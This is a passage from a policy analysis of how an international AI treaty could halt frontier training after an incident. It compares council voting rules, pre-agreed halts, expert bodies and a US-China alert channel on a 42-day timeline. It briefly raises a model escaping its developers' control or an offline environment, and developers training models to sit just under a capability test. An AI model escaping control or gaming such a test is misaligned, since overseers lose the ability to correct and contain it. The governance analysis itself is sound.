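| Agreement | 5 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Legal effect | 183 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| National orders | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Compliance | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 396 | 41 | 30 | 7 |

The ozone-style procedure is far too slow for the six weeks available. Its notice period alone is more than four times that long, and the whole procedure would take 213 days even without its waiting period.

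The two councils differ only in their voting rule, and majority voting saves 11 days. Both councils stop the rivals within the 42-day deadline, but the one that decides by consensus has only a day to spare. It would miss the deadline if a single objector held out for more than 15 days, and there would be no halt at all if the objector never gave way. A majority power therefore matters mainly when a state would not soon have agreed anyway.

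However, the two-thirds vote cannot make up for delays in obtaining and checking the evidence. If this took governments more than 26 days instead of 14, the voting council would miss the deadline too.

The pre-agreed halt is fastest because the members have already agreed on the warning signs and their parliaments have already passed the necessary laws. The developers stop by day 7. The members then examine the evidence and meet on the same schedule as the council, so a majority could lift the halt on day 20. If the members don't act, the measure stays in place, as with reverse consensus in WTO disputes.

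### How the timeline compares with AI companies' decisions in 2026

On 1 October, 11 days after the incident, OpenAI resumed training with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. If the company in the imagined case also paused for 11 days, it would be training again more than two weeks before the voting council's order stopped its rivals.

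Another developer, Anthropic, has proposed a fixed delay that would not depend on an incident. In November its chief executive outlined a law that would include a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models, faster and faster (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

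| Interval | Length | Procedures that would finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause | 11 days | Pre-agreed halt |
| Anthropic's own wait | 14 days | Pre-agreed halt |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least 42 days | Pre-agreed halt and both councils |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | Pre-agreed halt and both councils |

On these assumptions, a compulsory 60-day wait would give governments far more extra time than the 11 days they would gain from voting. But the wait would apply only when a company wanted to use a finished model to develop its successor, so it would not stop the rivals' training runs in the imagined case.

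### The case for a majority power

The main argument for a majority power is that a two-thirds vote would stop any single state from preventing a halt. Suppose one of the 60 members has no leading AI company but earns a lot from data centres that one of the rivals rents. Under consensus, it could demand payment for its agreement or hold out in the hope that the rival finishes first. At the 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, where the parties could not vote, the most reluctant states lost nothing by waiting.

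The possibility of a vote can also speed up consensus. If the reluctant state expects to lose a vote in three days, it may prefer to use that time to bargain for a concession, such as an early review of the halt. The council could then reach consensus as quickly as it could vote.

As in trade talks, this works only if the state believes that the others would vote. Members that have decided everything by consensus for years might not start outvoting one another in a crisis.

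A collective order would also have an authority that companies' pauses lack. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic wants to limit the speed of a commercial race it is currently winning. A company that pauses voluntarily decides for itself when to resume. OpenAI said in September that it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

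Companies also have reason to want such an order because they may lose their position if they pause alone, while the danger continues elsewhere. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing from what would happen if one developer paused and others did not. An order binding every developer would answer that objection. It might also protect companies from accusations of collusion. TechSpot reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's support for Amodei's call for a slowdown helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

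### Would the outvoted states obey?

The developers of the most advanced models are in very few states, chiefly the United States and China. In the imagined treaty, two-thirds is 40 of the 60 members, so the halt could pass without a vote from any state that has such a developer. If it passed by 58 votes to 2, with the United States and China opposed, and both ignored the result, all three companies could carry on training.

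A state will obey a vote it has lost only if it values future cooperation more than what it gives up by complying. A government that thinks the next few months will decide who leads in AI would give up a great deal by obeying a vote to stop. It may also expect to need the other members less once it leads.

President Donald Trump's statements suggest that the American government sees AI partly in this way. Condon reports that in September Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI, but later told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot". Later that month Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026),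 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Even Amodei, who wants development to slow down, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

These statements are weaker evidence of how countries would act in an emergency than they seem. Trump was rejecting a slowdown that might let China catch up, whereas a halt that stopped both countries would preserve the American lead. The country that was behind would have more reason to refuse. The leading country might still refuse if it suspected the other of training in secret, so its decision would depend more on inspections than on how many states had voted for the halt.

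Strong shared evidence could also change what a government thinks it would lose by stopping. If officials in Washington and Beijing became convinced that the model might escape their own control, they would no longer see finishing it first as winning, and they would want to stop regardless of the voting rule. If they remained unconvinced, a vote by 58 other states would probably not persuade them.

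The United States and China might also refuse to join a treaty that let other members outvote them. The existing proposals for AI treaties all protect the United States from being outvoted, and one protects China too. If both countries had a veto, a majority could overrule only the other members. That would still be useful against states that make advanced chips or chipmaking machines, or that host large data centres. A developer might otherwise move its training to such a country when its own government ordered it to stop. But these states could help enforce a halt only after the United States and China had accepted it.

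### Mistakes and abuse

A faster procedure leaves less time to discover that a warning is wrong. In the imagined case, the pre-agreed halt stops the developers on day 7 and the members can lift it on day 20, so a false alarm means 13 lost days of training. If only one warning in ten were genuine, the nine false alarms would add up to 117 lost days. That delay might be worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe, but it would be hard to defend if the one genuine warning concerned something minor.

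False alarms could also make real warnings rarer. Most of the evidence would come from the developers' own monitoring, and a company might hesitate to report a suspicious result if doing so would stop its own training for two weeks. A company that had fallen behind might instead exaggerate a minor problem to stop its competitors. Both risks are inferences, but they suggest that the treaty should protect those who report honestly and let an independent body check their claims.

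Halting AI development can be dangerous. Amodei argues that advanced AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If a halt stopped careful developers but missed a secret project, that project could overtake them. A halt that covered only training, and let companies keep using their existing models, would reduce this risk.

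A majority could also misuse its power. States without advanced AI companies might keep a halt in force long after the danger had passed, to obtain cheap access to models or hold back an economic rival. If all 60 members vote, 30 states are enough to keep the halt in place when lifting it requires a simple majority, and 21 are enough when it requires two-thirds.

The members could guard against this by making every halt expire after, say, 30 days unless two-thirds of them renewed it. They could also require a separate majority among the states that host leading developers, similar to the separate majorities for developed and developing countries in the ozone treaty. But the effect of this second safeguard depends on the number of hosts. With five, three would be a majority and no host could block a decision alone, whereas with only two, a majority would mean both, so each would have a veto.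 Because so few states lead in AI, it is hard to protect them from abuse without letting them block a justified halt.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

The pre-agreed halt was fastest in the timeline, but members would have to consent to it before they knew which country's developers it would stop. Their consent might be easier to get then than in a crisis, because each would be giving up a possible future advantage instead of a present one. It would be harder to get if one country had a clear lead and expected to be the first to trigger the halt.

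OpenAI has used a similar rule internally. Under procedures it announced in August 2026, monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. The automatic shutdown failed a month later, which shows that such a rule also needs working equipment and staff who can stop the run by hand.

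States would find it harder to agree on the trigger. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would need a test that both American and Chinese officials accepted, and developers would have a reason to train models that scored just below the limit. An incident, such as a model escaping from an offline environment, is easier to recognise, but by then the danger has already appeared.

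The members would also have to make the commitment hard to abandon. Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because the promise was its own policy. A treaty could require states to give long notice before leaving and to write the trigger into national law. Neither measure would stop a government determined to break the agreement, but both would give the other members some warning.

### Delegating the decision to experts

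A technical body could decide whether a trigger had been met, or order a short halt on its own authority while governments considered the evidence. MIRI's draft treaty has such a body for changing the limits on training. Delegation shortens the agreement stage because the experts do not need instructions from 60 governments. It could shorten the evidence stage even more if the experts already worked inside the companies.

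Amodei proposes something similar on a national scale. Outside evaluators would work at AI companies with access similar to employees', and Anthropic has begun working with some. Outsiders can find problems a company has missed. KSL reports that two evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

An international version would be much harder to set up, because the evaluators would see secrets with commercial and military value. China and the United States would each have to let foreign evaluators into their companies. Each government could instead use its own evaluators and share only their conclusions, but the other would have to trust those conclusions in a dispute where both had a reason to lie. Experts can also disagree about the evidence, so the body would need its own voting rule.

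### Silence procedures

Under a silence procedure, a halt could pass if no member objected within a set period, such as 48 hours. If this replaced the council's meeting and vote, it would cut the total time from 30 days to 27. The procedure needs little more than a reliable way to reach every government and officials who can answer at any hour. But small states might consent by default, a risk that Naidu also sees at the WTO.

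If one objection defeats the proposal, a determined state has the same veto as under consensus. The members could instead require objections from a third of them, as the shipping treaty does for its amendments. But that would be another form of majority power, and the outvoted states would have the same reasons to disobey.

### An agreement among the host states

If only a few governments can stop the most advanced training, they could agree among themselves and leave the other members out of the first decision. The United States and China took a small step in this direction in September 2026, when they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each government should be able to warn the other quickly when one of its models is involved in a serious incident, according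 to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

EconoTimes reports, however, that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A warning also does not oblige the other side to act. To halt training, the two governments would need to agree on what counts as a serious incident, how to check each other's evidence, and how to confirm that both countries' developers had stopped.

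Even without a promise to halt, a working channel could save time. If it cut the evidence stage from 14 days to three, the council that decides by consensus would need 30 days instead of 41. A two-thirds vote would save the same 11 days, but it would mainly help the other 58 governments overrule a government that objects, while the channel would help the two governments whose consent matters most.

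The drawback is that either the United States or China could block the agreement, and other states would have no say in a decision that might affect their safety. A wider treaty could give those states the right to see the evidence and demand an immediate meeting, and two-thirds of them could vote to recommend a halt. The recommendation would not bind the United States or China, but either government would have to reject it openly if its developers kept training.
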